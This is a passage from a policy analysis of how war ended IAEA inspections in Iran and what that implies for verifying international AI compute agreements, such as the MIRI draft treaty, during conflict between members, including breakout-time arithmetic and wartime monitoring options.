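| Period | Bushehr | Other undamaged sites | Attacked sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 June to late August 2025 | No inspections | No inspections | No inspections |
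| Late August 2025 to 27 February 2026 | Inspected | All but one inspected at least once | No inspections |
| 28 February to 31 May 2026 | No inspections | No inspections | No inspections |
| June to mid-November 2026 | Inspected in June and September | No inspections | No inspections |

Bushehr is unusual because Russia supplies its fuel. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that favours pressure on Iran, attributes inspectors' continued access to Russian insistence. This is plausible, since Iran depends on Russia for the plant and for votes at the United Nations. Iran also reveals little by allowing the visits, because fuel enriched to 4.5% is far from weapons grade. A similar arrangement might work for some AI data centres if the host depended on a foreign chip supplier that made inspections a condition of supply.

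At the November board meeting, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", but Iran did not let inspections resume (Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026)). On 29 November Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, ruled out inspections under threat while the IAEA refused to condemn the strikes (Press TV's *Iran's nuclear chief* (2026)). On 7 December Iranian state media reported him as saying that there were no IAEA inspectors in Iran and that the country's Leader had not authorised talks (Press TV's *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks* (2026)).

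### What the IAEA can no longer verify

Natural uranium contains less than 1% uranium-235, the isotope that fuels a reactor or a bomb, and enrichment raises that share. Weapons-grade uranium is about 90% uranium-235. The IAEA estimated that when the bombing began, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kg. Iran also had 184.1 kg enriched up to 20% and several tonnes enriched less than that.

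The IAEA treats 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb. At 60% enrichment, that takes about 42 kg of uranium (25 ÷ 0.6). Iran's stock would therefore supply ten bombs if Iran enriched it further, which is the basis of Grossi's warning of as many as ten.

Inspectors should check such material every month, because a country could turn it into weapon components within weeks. By December 2026 they had missed about seventeen monthly checks in a row. In its safeguards report for 2025, the IAEA could draw no conclusion about the uranium it had been unable to verify.

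Much of the uranium enriched to 20% and 60% was in tunnels at Isfahan before the attacks. In February 2026 the IAEA told Iran that commercial satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the tunnel entrance and asked to inspect, but Iran refused. The images could not show whether the vehicles were carrying uranium, clearing rubble or doing something else. The whole 60% stock, which Iran kept as uranium hexafluoride, would weigh only about 650 kg without its containers, so Iran could move it with very few lorries.

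The IAEA does not know the new Isfahan plant's exact location, whether it contains nuclear material or whether it ever operated. Iran wrote in February 2026 that the plant had also been attacked. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* places it inside the same tunnel complex, but no inspector has confirmed this. The IAEA offered to begin by examining the plant's design documents at an office in Tehran, which would not have required visiting a bombed site, but Iran did not accept.

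No one outside Iran has a reliable count of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, because the IAEA lost access to the workshops that make them in 2021. Iranian officials have said that the damage has stopped the country from enriching uranium. If that is true, Iran's breakout time depends on how much uranium it can recover and how quickly it can assemble enough centrifuges at a site that hasn't been bombed, and inspectors can't confirm either.

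### Iran's case for refusing, and the replies

Iran's main argument is that a country under attack cannot be expected to admit inspectors as usual. In February 2026 it wrote to the IAEA that continuing threats made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". Grossi replied the next day that Iran could not make its cooperation conditional on the removal of perceived threats. The second round of attacks began less than four weeks later, so the threat was real.

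In September, Najafi cited the Vienna Convention's rules on impossibility and changed circumstances to argue that Iran had "neither stopped nor suspended" its obligations but was unable to perform them. He also argued that the IAEA had suspended inspections first, by withdrawing its staff. The IAEA did stop first, although the IAEA (2025) recorded that it did so for safety reasons and that Iran agreed. The claim that Iran never suspended anything is hard to reconcile with the law its president signed in July 2025.

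In a joint reply, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accepted that safety concerns had affected the IAEA's work (Farrey, 2026, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*). But they pointed out that the IAEA saw no current technical or nuclear safety reason to keep inspectors out, and added that Iran could not suspend safeguards "under any circumstances". The IAEA's board had taken the same position in June, in a resolution that passed by 21 votes to 3 with 10 abstentions (*Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, 2026).

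Both sides overstate their case. The general law of treaties recognises temporary impossibility as a ground for suspension, so the claim that safeguards cannot be suspended "under any circumstances" goes too far. The Vienna Convention strictly covers only treaties between states, but its rules on these points are widely accepted as applying more generally. Impossibility could plausibly excuse Iran from opening a collapsed tunnel, but it cannot excuse Iran from reporting what happened to its uranium, which the safeguards agreement also requires, or from opening laboratories in Tehran that inspectors had visited a few months earlier.

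Iran also fears what others might do with the inspectors' information. In a letter described in the IAEA's November 2026 report, it objected to an American offer of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme and asked for assurances that nobody would disclose or misuse what the IAEA learned. Iran has some reason for concern. The board's resolution of November 2025 asked Grossi to report the locations of Iran's uranium as well as the quantities. The board, which includes the United States, has released these reports to the public. A full answer from Iran would have given the United States a list of targets five months after it bombed Iran and three months before it did so again.

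Iran also complained that the IAEA never condemned the strikes. Grossi told the board on the first day that nuclear facilities must never be attacked, but he did not condemn the attackers. Neutrality had helped the IAEA stay in Ukraine, but it worked against the agency in Iran. There the agency needed only Iran's consent, and Iran saw neutrality as siding with the attackers.

Iran and the board also disagree about the burden of proof. Najafi noted that the IAEA has never reported the diversion of "even one gram" of Iranian nuclear material. The board objects that the IAEA cannot verify that none has been diverted. The board has the stronger argument, because safeguards are supposed to provide positive assurance, but the IAEA's inability to give that assurance is not evidence that Iran has a bomb programme.

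### Strikes, distrust or bargaining?

The strikes best explain when the inspections stopped. The day before the attacks, inspectors still had access to Iran's declared enrichment plants, and Iran had just agreed to let them into a new one. Over the previous four years, distrust had led Iran to refuse additional checks but not to close these plants. Those refusals made the later loss of access more damaging, because the IAEA had no up-to-date count of centrifuges when the war began.

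Between the two wars, Iran admitted inspectors to almost every undamaged facility but to none of the nine it regarded as attacked. Coe and Vaynman's transparency-security trade-off would predict this pattern. Inspections of a bombed plant would show the attackers what they had missed, but they would learn little from a visit to a research reactor in Tehran.

But fear of attack cannot easily explain why Iran has not provided even a confidential outline of what survived, or why its conditions have kept changing. In June 2026 it wanted a final deal before any visits to the enrichment sites. In August Eslami asked for an approved protocol for inspections in wartime (Press TV's *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026)), and in November he wanted a condemnation. These conditions look more like bargaining. Uncertainty about 440.9 kg of uranium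 is one of the few things Iran can still trade for an end to sanctions and attacks, and letting inspectors weigh the containers would remove much of that uncertainty.

Some of the evidence that Iran was bargaining is weaker than it looks. Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement on the day of a hostile IAEA board vote, which suggests retaliation, but it had already declared the agreement void and had never carried it out. It also admitted inspectors to more undamaged sites in the months after the vote. Bargaining is hard to separate from fear of another attack as a motive, because the uranium is both Iran's best bargaining chip and the most likely target.

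Most likely, the strikes led Iran to close the sites to inspectors, and bargaining has prolonged the closure. The attackers could have tested this by credibly promising not to bomb the sites again and seeing whether Iran opened them. Instead they attacked during negotiations, which left Iran with little reason to believe such a promise.

Outside pressure has had little effect. Iran has already suffered two bombing campaigns and a blockade, so it has less to fear from a referral to the Security Council, where Russia and China can veto new penalties. At a Council meeting in October, Grossi again asked for immediate access and called it "Iran's legal obligation" (Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026)), but the sites stayed closed. The strikes may have set back Iran's ability to enrich uranium, but they also ended the inspections that showed how much enriched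 uranium it had. An AI agreement that allowed its members to use force to uphold it, as the MIRI draft would, could lose its inspections in the same way.

### How inspectors would rebuild the baseline

To restore continuity of knowledge, inspectors would need a new baseline, meaning a fresh account of what exists and where, which they can check and then keep up to date. The IAEA has told Iran what this would take:

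1. Iran sends a special report on its highly enriched and low-enriched uranium, stating what it still has, where it is and what was lost.
2. It updates the design information for each damaged plant, so that inspectors know which parts still exist and what the plant can now do.
3. The IAEA and Iran agree on how inspectors can enter the damaged sites safely, with some allowance for Iran's security concerns.
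4. Inspectors compare each site with its design information and verify the nuclear material there.

In the last step, inspectors count and weigh the containers, measure the enrichment with radiation detectors and send samples to laboratories. If a container has an intact IAEA seal from before the attacks, they can rely largely on the earlier measurement. They then compare the total with the last reliable figure. For the 60% uranium, that figure is slightly uncertain because the final 8 kg was an estimate.

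Bombing destroys material as well as records. Uranium hexafluoride reacts with moisture in the air, so if a container burst, its contents would now be spread through the rubble, where nobody could measure them accurately. If inspectors accounted for 90% of the uranium enriched to 60%, the missing 44 kg would contain about 26 kg of uranium-235, slightly more than the amount the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb. Even if Iran told the truth about a burst container, it might be unable to prove it, much as Iraq could not prove that it had secretly destroyed weapons.

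The centrifuges would be harder still to account for. Inspectors would need Iran's production records since February 2021, and access to workshops and suppliers to check those records. They would also have to look for undeclared sites. The IAEA has said that it cannot give credible assurance about undeclared material or activities unless Iran resumes applying the Additional Protocol.

South Africa is the encouraging precedent. It joined the NPT in 1991 after secretly building and then dismantling six nuclear weapons. Inspectors compared its declared uranium with years of operating records from its enrichment plant, and by 1993 they had found no sign that the declaration was incomplete. But South Africa wanted to be believed, its plant had not been bombed, and its records had survived. Iran's government would also have to want to be believed, and it would probably have to feel safe from attack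 first.

The IAEA now seems to accept that full access will not return all at once. In November 2026 it encouraged Iran to consider "technical and gradual measures" that would let inspectors return. An obvious first step is the special report, which Iran could write without letting anyone into a bombed site. Iran would still have to either trust the IAEA to keep the locations secret or leave them out of the first version.

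After a war, an AI inspectorate could likewise start by asking the host to list its surviving chips by serial number. Inspectors would compare the list with the makers' sales records before visiting any site. Some chips in a bombed data centre would be burnt beyond identification, so the inspectorate would have to decide in advance how many missing chips it could tolerate. At a site with 100,000 chips, a 10% shortfall would be 10,000 chips, enough for a substantial hidden training run.

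## What proposed AI agreements say about war and exit

The MIRI draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), is one of the fullest attempts to write an AI agreement as a treaty. It has fifteen articles, most of them with commentary. Scher and colleagues offer it as an illustration and expect governments to change many of the details. The draft would let members attack each other's data centres in some circumstances, but it has no rule on what happens to inspections if members are at war.

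### How the MIRI draft would work

The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less compute than developers used for models near the state of the art in August 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval in advance. Members would have to keep any cluster of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s at a declared site under continuous monitoring. Every 90 days they would submit an updated register of these chips, with their locations and serial numbers.

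A council would govern the agreement, with only the United States and China as members at first. New decisions would need consensus. A technical body would do the daily work, but either council member could veto its decisions. Other countries could join the agreement but would not get a vote. A French laboratory that wanted to start a run above 10²² FLOP would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors present at the data centre.

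A member that suspected hidden work could ask for a challenge inspection, under these rules:

- Both council members must approve it.
- The host must then give access within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials from another member may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it.
- The host and the accuser must both approve the inspectors.
- No member has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year, unless the council agrees to change the limit.

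The limit of 20 is a guess, as Scher and colleagues admit many of their numbers are. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. He argues that each figure was a political judgement about how much doubt to accept. The treaty the two countries signed that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that required inspectors.

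The MIRI draft bases its challenge inspections on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention but reverses the rule on approval. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused votes. The draft would allow the United States or China to block an inspection of its own territory.

A member could also raise a formal concern about another's conduct. The other member would have to acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, half the time the convention allows. If the explanation was unsatisfactory, the council could investigate. If it found a violation, it could order more monitoring, make the member give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend the use of force. Scher and colleagues hope the deadlines are short enough that members will wait for a ruling before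 they attack.

### No clause on war or suspension

None of the fifteen articles covers a war between members or lets a member suspend its obligations. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent for numerical limits and declarations but do not adopt its wartime clause.

The general law of treaties would therefore have to fill the gap. The preamble would help a member that wanted the limits to continue, because it warns that superintelligence "would lead to the deaths of all people".

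The inspection rules are much less suited to wartime. The technical body must give the United States and China everything it learns, unfiltered. If the two countries were at war, it would have to keep giving each an up-to-date list of the other's data centres. This would be an extreme case of Coe and Vaynman's transparency-security trade-off. The draft also has members move their chips into fewer places, partly because concentrated chips are easier to "surveil and disable".

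Other rules would cause practical problems during a war. A member must normally give 14 days' notice and get approval before moving chips, although it may report an emergency move afterwards. A chip burnt in an air raid would still count as working until inspectors certified its destruction, and they might not reach it for years.

The draft makes some allowance for secrecy by letting sensitive sites have more automatic monitoring and fewer visits from foreign inspectors. This might keep some checks going for as long as the equipment worked, but both powers would still receive the results.

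Taiwan is a particular difficulty because it makes most of the world's AI chips and a dispute over it is the most likely cause of a war between the United States and China. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could accept inspections without becoming a member, as it already does with the IAEA. In a war over the island, inspectors would probably have to leave its chip factories, and the draft would then require production to stop. Taiwan would have little reason to comply while it was under attack, and any chips it made would go untracked.

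### What a council member at war could block

If the United States and China fought, each would keep its council seat and its veto under the draft. The draft does not stop a council member from voting on its own conduct.

| Decision | Rule in the draft | If either power objects |
|---|---|---|
| Hold a challenge inspection | Council consensus | No inspection |
| Find that a member broke the agreement | Presumably council consensus | No finding |
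| Tighten a training limit | The head of the technical body may do so for 30 days; the council must then approve | The old limit returns after 30 days |
| Appoint a new head of the technical body | The council appoints for four years | The post falls vacant when the term ends |
| Start a training run above 10²² FLOP in any member country | American and Chinese inspectors approve it on site | The run cannot start |
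| Rule that an attack on a data centre was unjustified | Presumably council consensus | No ruling |

The Korean armistice commission had two members from each side and deadlocked. This council would start with one from each. Adding members would not help, since the draft would presumably give each new member a veto too.

The consensus rule makes sense because neither power is likely to join an agreement that others could change against its will. The rule also prevents either power from loosening the limits alone during a war. But a country can keep a veto over new obligations without having one over inspections of its own sites, as the Chemical Weapons Convention shows.

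### Permission to attack

Article XII of the draft allows "protective actions" against any state or group, inside or outside the agreement, if credible evidence shows that it is developing superintelligence or is about to. These can include cyber-attacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. They must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, although in an emergency the attacker may skip sanctions and diplomacy. The attacker must publicly state its targets and the conditions under which it would stop. It may not annex territory or use the attack to change a government.

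The bar for using force is lower than this suggests, because the draft presumes that anyone who carries out unauthorised AI development beyond the draft's limits is trying to build superintelligence. Evidence of one oversized training run could therefore be enough to permit an attack. The attacker also judges that evidence for itself, since the council reviews the attack only afterwards.

Members promise not to retaliate against a measured attack of this kind or treat it as a provocation or an act of aggression. Under the International Law Commission's 2011 articles, this promise would affect who could lawfully suspend inspections. If Article XII covered the attack, the attacked state could hardly claim self-defence as a reason to close its sites. If it did not, the attacker might count as an aggressor and lose its own right to suspend inspections. If the United States or China were the attacker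 or the target, it could stop the council from settling the question. The UN Charter, which restricts the use of force, would also override the promise wherever the two conflicted.

### From suspicion to closed sites

Suppose American satellites detect unusual heat at an industrial site in China. (China could just as easily be the accuser.) Under the draft, events could unfold as follows:

1. The United States raises a formal concern. Within five days, China explains that the site is an aluminium smelter, which uses about as much power as a large data centre.
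2. The United States asks for a challenge inspection. China uses its council vote to refuse, perhaps because the site also does military work.
3. American officials take the refusal as further evidence. They argue that a forbidden training run could finish within days and that sanctions would be too slow.
4. The United States bombs the site and publishes its reasons.
5. China denies any violation and calls the attack aggression. It sends the American inspectors home and closes its other data centres.
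6. The attacks should end once the coalition certifies that the forbidden work has stopped, but its inspectors no longer have access. The United States has to decide for itself whether to continue.

All of this could happen even if China had not cheated. As an invented example, suppose 5% of suspicious sites are real violations, and intelligence agencies correctly flag 90% of these but also flag 10% of the innocent sites. Out of 1,000 suspicious sites, they would flag 45 real violations and 95 innocent sites, so about two in three accusations would be wrong. This is why "credible evidence" is a weak safeguard when inspectors cannot visit the sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's approval rule, China alone could not have blocked the inspection at step 2, but it could still have refused to let the inspectors in.

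### Would an explicit threat deter cheating?

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that similar agreements often leave the possibility of force unstated. They state it because they think their agreement depends on deterrence, which works better when everyone knows the consequences of cheating. Written rules can also limit abuse. They particularly want to deter a government that wrongly believes it would benefit from building superintelligence.

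The historical cases give them some support, because threats of force sped up disarmament in Germany in 1921 and got inspectors back into Iraq in 2002. But the occupation of the Ruhr stopped inspections in Germany in 1923, and actual or imminent attacks stopped them in Iraq in 1998 and in Iran in 2025.

Scher and colleagues cite the bombings of Iraq and Iran as precedents for Article XII. They caution that a precedent shows only that a measure is feasible, not that it will work. Even so, both cases are poor models for an agreement that depends on inspections. Yugoslavia did readmit inspectors soon after NATO bombed it, but NATO had not attacked it over arms limits.

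Germany, Iraq and Iran were also much weaker than the countries threatening them. The United States and China have nuclear weapons and could destroy each other's data centres, so each might doubt that the other would attack. A country that believed the threat might bury its data centres or surround them with air defences, which could make inspections harder.

Article XII would give an innocent country a strong reason to keep inspectors, because they could clear it of a false accusation. This incentive would be strongest before the first attack, because a country that had been bombed despite admitting inspectors would have little reason to think they protected it.

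### Leaving the agreement

A member could withdraw from the MIRI draft if extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk. It would have to give 12 months' notice and let other members remove or permanently disable its large chip clusters during that time. After it left, others could still attack it if they had credible evidence that it was working towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues say these conditions go beyond any they could readily find in earlier treaties, and they mention tougher options, such as kill switches.

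A country at war could hardly accept such terms. Many wars last less than 12 months, and the country would be giving up computers that its armed forces might be using. It would be easier to remain a member in name and refuse to admit inspectors, and stricter conditions for leaving lawfully make this unlawful refusal more attractive.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) proposes an easier exit. Its example is a five-year cap on training computation, signed by China and the members of NATO. A new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. If members could not agree on them after five years, they could extend the agreement for two more years or end it. A member could leave earlier on four months' notice if extraordinary events required it. Finke chose four months because that is roughly the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre. A member that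 saw an outsider start building one could be free of the cap by the time the outsider finished.

Finke writes about a rival outside the agreement and does not discuss war between members. If the United States and China fought, every other signatory would belong to an alliance led by the United States, leaving few neutral countries to supply inspectors. Finke expects members to comply mainly to protect their reputations, but a country at war with another member would care less about its reputation with that member.

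His review of earlier treaties covers the termination rules of the Washington Naval Treaty but not its wartime clause. He notes that the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons delays withdrawal during an armed conflict, much as the landmine ban does. No member has tried to leave the 2017 treaty, but Ukraine's suspension of the landmine ban suggests that a country fighting for survival may not follow such a rule.

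A government at war would find a four-month notice period easier to respect than a 12-month one, and might let inspectors stay until the period ended. But a government planning an attack could give notice four months in advance and start the war with no treaty limits on its AI.

### Other ways of handling conflict

Research on verification often does not address conflict. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), an overview of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, ends its analysis at the detection of a violation and leaves out how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. Shih and colleagues focus on those two countries and discuss how verification based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure could support commitments that both governments want to keep. Their abstract does not mention conflict between the two. Proofs could be especially useful in wartime if they let a country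 show its compliance without admitting the enemy's inspectors, though the country could still stop supplying the proofs.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect that if one country tried to dominate the others through superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project. The rivals might start with covert interference and cyber-attacks, then bomb data centres if those failed. The paper calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence. It does not depend on a treaty or a host country's consent, so war would not end it the way war could end inspections.

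War would still weaken this form of deterrence. In peacetime, an attack on a data centre sends a fairly clear message that the owner should stop a particular project. If the two countries were already bombing each other, the owner might see it as just another attack on its war effort. It would also have less reason to stop the project, since the bombing would continue anyway.

A more gradual approach would leave less for a war to interrupt. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to develop joint guidelines on rapid gains in AI capability and to prepare verification measures. Scher and colleagues also describe a possible path to their full agreement, starting with joint declarations. The two governments would later exchange confidential annual reports on their most important AI systems, including the locations and capacities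 of data centres, and would test ways of checking chip use before agreeing to limits. Like the Indian and Pakistani site lists, these reports might continue during a crisis that stopped inspections.

### The sceptics' case

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, oppose such agreements altogether. Writing in the journal of the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, they argue that China wants AI arms control because it intends to cheat. They say American companies would have to comply by law, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. They add that China is behind in leading models and the chips to run them, so it would gain from a slowdown that bound only the United States. As precedents, they cite Germany's evasion of the Versailles Treaty and Soviet violations during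 the Cold War.

Dodge and Hochberg also consider meaningful verification "almost impossible" against an adversary. The same model can write a legal brief or a phishing campaign, with no change that an inspector could count. They add that existing chip controls are widely evaded. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and a Reuters review found at least eleven Chinese organisations seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services. They want the United States and its allies to deny China chips, manufacturing tools and cloud access instead, and cite estimates that the advantage from such controls could last five to ten years.

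Vice President JD Vance has expressed a milder version of this worry. When asked about pausing dangerous AI development, he said he did not know, because China might not pause too. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a technical paper on verification, quotes his answer.

The phishing example involves the use of a finished model, whereas the MIRI draft mainly limits the training of new ones. Scher and colleagues agree that use would be much harder to check than training. They thought this mattered less because the models of August 2025 did not seem capable enough to help much in building superintelligence. That assumption becomes less reliable as models do more AI research, so the sceptics' objection has grown stronger.

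The sceptics' case is weaker on training. The Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* makes pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics, and still concludes that countries could probably verify rules for AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Privacy-preserving computation could reduce leaks, according to an article in Lawfare. It lets a country run an agreed program on its secret data and prove that the result is genuine without showing the data. However, it would not reveal an undeclared data centre.

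China's willingness to comply is harder to judge. *Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay on how an AI treaty might fail in China, warns that Chinese regulators can lack the independence or power to uphold even national law. It also notes that IAEA inspectors already work in China alongside Chinese nuclear authorities. This is a limited precedent, because China is a recognised nuclear-weapon state and chooses which facilities to offer for inspection.

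Dodge and Hochberg's history is selective. Germany evaded the Versailles limits, but it rearmed on a large scale only after the inspectors had left. The Soviet Union largely kept to the main SALT limits. American law also restrains the United States less than they suggest, since a president can withdraw from an agreement, as happened with the Iran nuclear deal and the Open Skies Treaty.

Dodge and Hochberg's own policy has a related weakness, because it depends on much of the same chip tracking. Smugglers who could evade a treaty's inspectors could probably evade export controls too. Dodge and Hochberg could answer that export controls still slow China down even if some chips get through, while a partly evaded treaty might slow only the United States.

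They are more convincing when they blame the failure of the Versailles limits on the Allies' unwillingness to enforce them. Article XII is meant to solve that problem, but force has often ended inspections. Daley proposes milder penalties that members would agree on in advance, starting with measures such as stricter inspections. These might work against a country that still wanted the agreement to survive, but probably not against one that had decided to fight.

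Dodge and Hochberg believe that China is planning to invade Taiwan. If they are right, an agreement might have to survive a war between its two most important members, and neither the MIRI draft nor Finke's proposal provides for such a war. But Dodge and Hochberg's alternative would not put any inspectors in Chinese data centres even in peacetime, so the United States would have to rely on satellites and spies.

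## How long an AI inspection gap could safely last

If a war kept inspectors out of data centres, other governments would have to notice a forbidden training run by other means and respond before it did harm. A safe inspection gap is shorter than breakout time, because noticing and responding also take time. In the largest data centres, breakout could take hours or days.

### The breakout arithmetic

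Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need 7.3 days to perform 10²² FLOP, the level at which training runs would start to need approval under the MIRI draft. They assume that the chips use 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs about twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic, and that they reach half their top speed. They call these assumptions realistic but optimistic. A single H100 would then need 16 × 7.3 ≈ 117 days for the same work, and a run of C FLOP on N chips would take:

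days = 117 × (C ÷ 10²²) ÷ N

| Number of H100s | 10²⁴ FLOP (the MIRI draft's limit) | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12 days | 117 days | 3.2 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 12 days | 117 days |
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 28 hours | 12 days |

The draft sets a stricter limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training of models that existed before the agreement. A site with 100,000 H100s could pass that limit in 17 minutes.

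The table assumes that the host already has working chips, loses no efficiency when it connects more of them and succeeds at the first attempt. A run on 100,000 chips would lose time to breakdowns and data passing between chips. If that halved the efficiency, 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 23 days instead of 12. The table also leaves out preparation. Developers normally run many experiments before a large training run, and a country that had obeyed a long ban might be out of practice. But it could write the code and collect the data while inspectors were still visiting, since neither takes many chips.

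Nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model would need, but recent evidence suggests that capable models need less than many outsiders had assumed. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported a December statement by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reported that some of these models advanced the frontier. It also reported that Anthropic has recommended since June that regulation of large developers' models begin at 10²⁵ FLOP, which 100,000 H100s could reach in 28 hours.

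On LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring computation. A reply pointed out that "most" does not rule out Anthropic's strongest models having used more. A host would also need methods as good as Anthropic's, and Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. Even so, a country with good enough methods and one very large data centre could match many of 2026's commercial models in under two weeks.

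An agreement could limit something other than FLOP. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses an OpenAI proposal to base limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text after its first stage of training. Pretraining loss would be a closer measure of what a model can do than FLOP, although it leaves out the second stage of training. But it would be harder to check during a war, because someone has to test the model itself to measure its loss.

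### Notice periods and past gaps

The deadlines in the MIRI draft are long compared with these breakout times. A host would have 24 hours to admit a challenge inspection, and in that time 100,000 H100s could perform 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than eight times the limit. In the five days allowed for answering a formal concern, they could perform about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Period | Length | Complete runs of 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 H100s | On 10,000 H100s |
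|---|---|---|---|
| India-Pakistan fighting, 2025 | 4 days | 0 | 0 |
| India-Pakistan war, 1971 | 13 days | 1 | 0 |
| Finke's proposed notice period | 4 months | 10 | 1 |
| The MIRI draft's notice period | 12 months | 31 | 3 |
| Gap at Iran's bombed sites, to early December 2026 | Almost 18 months | 46 | 4 |
| Gap in Germany, 1923-24 | About 20 months | 52 | 5 |
| Gap in Iraq, 1998-2002 | Almost 4 years | About 120 | 12 |

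Finke's figure of four months is already shorter than the notice periods in most international agreements, at the 28th percentile of 86. It is based on the time an outsider would need to build a data centre, but a member might already have one, so the safe gap could be even shorter.

The longest safe gap is the breakout time minus the time other governments need to detect a violation and respond. Suppose the limit is 10²⁶ FLOP and they need 30 days. They could leave a country with 10,000 H100s unchecked for about 87 days. A country with 100,000 could reach the limit before they responded, so no gap would be safe. The largest AI data centres each have more than 100,000 H100-equivalents, according to Scher and colleagues, so no gap would be safe for the United States or China either unless something slowed them down.

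Governments have more time in Gan's model of a pause because it measures how long a trailing country would need to catch up with a leader, not to complete one run. At the start of the pause, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up. Compute doubles every six months in the model, so after two years the follower needs only 5.74 months. In Gan's example, the agreement stops being sustainable once the time available for a response falls below 6.89 months. A follower with as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months from the start. Gan presents these numbers as a scenario, not a forecast.

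The same growth would shorten the times in the breakout table. If a country's chip stock doubled every six months, a run that took 12 days at the start would take 3 days a year later. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, which would reduce those 3 days to about one. To slow both trends, their draft would restrict AI research and allow limits on chip production.

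### What still works after the inspectors leave

Some monitoring could continue without inspectors, but a host at war would have ways to defeat each method.

| Method | What it could show | How a host could defeat it | How mature it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | New buildings, cooling equipment and heat | Build underground, send heat into a lake, or attack the satellites | Routine in arms control; less proven for finding data centres |
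| Power measurements | Roughly how much computing a site does | Disconnect the meter, or put the data centre inside a power station | Meters exist, but converting their readings into FLOP needs more research |
| Sealed cameras and sensors | Whether chips have moved, and how much data passes between them | Cut the link, break the seal or withhold power | Routine in nuclear safeguards; many of the AI versions do not exist yet |
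| Chip-based reports | Where a chip is, or what it has run | Disconnect the chip, or extract its secret key and send false reports | Needs years of development |

Satellites are best at finding large hidden sites. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) consider infrared images particularly promising, because AI chips give off a lot of heat that is hard to mask. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate data centres with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and think sites with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find. A hidden site with 1,000 H100s would need more than three years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, but it could exceed the MIRI draft's limit in 12 days. A host might also connect several such sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*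 warns that advances in distributed training could let many data centres act as one.

Power readings are more useful at known sites. Wasil and colleagues suggest that governments could estimate how much computation a site has done from power readings, obtained from meters or by stealing data from the electricity grid. A sudden rise might be a warning in peacetime, but during a war a data centre might run at full power for weeks because the armed forces were using it to analyse intelligence. The readings would look much the same if it were training a forbidden model.

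A sealed sensor could help tell the two apart by recording the traffic between chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes "network taps" that would compare this traffic with the work the host had declared. Both sides would examine the taps before installation. If the host cut the link to the outside, the taps could keep recording for inspectors to read later, as IAEA cameras in Ukraine did, but they could not warn anyone in the meantime. The basic technique is familiar, since the IAEA has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites, but the paper warns that hosts could probably get round the AI versions until researchers make substantial progress.

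Chips could send reports from anywhere with an internet connection. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* explains that a chip could prove its rough location by how quickly it responded to servers around the world. A rough location would be of limited use for targeting air strikes, so the method should be easier to accept in wartime. But if reports stopped, outsiders could not tell whether the host had disconnected the chips or an air raid had cut the cable. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop chip security that could withstand secret cheating by a state.

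Insiders can also report violations, and this needs no new technology. The MIRI draft would offer them asylum. During a war, though, an engineer who told foreigners about a data centre might face a treason charge, so fewer people would take the risk.

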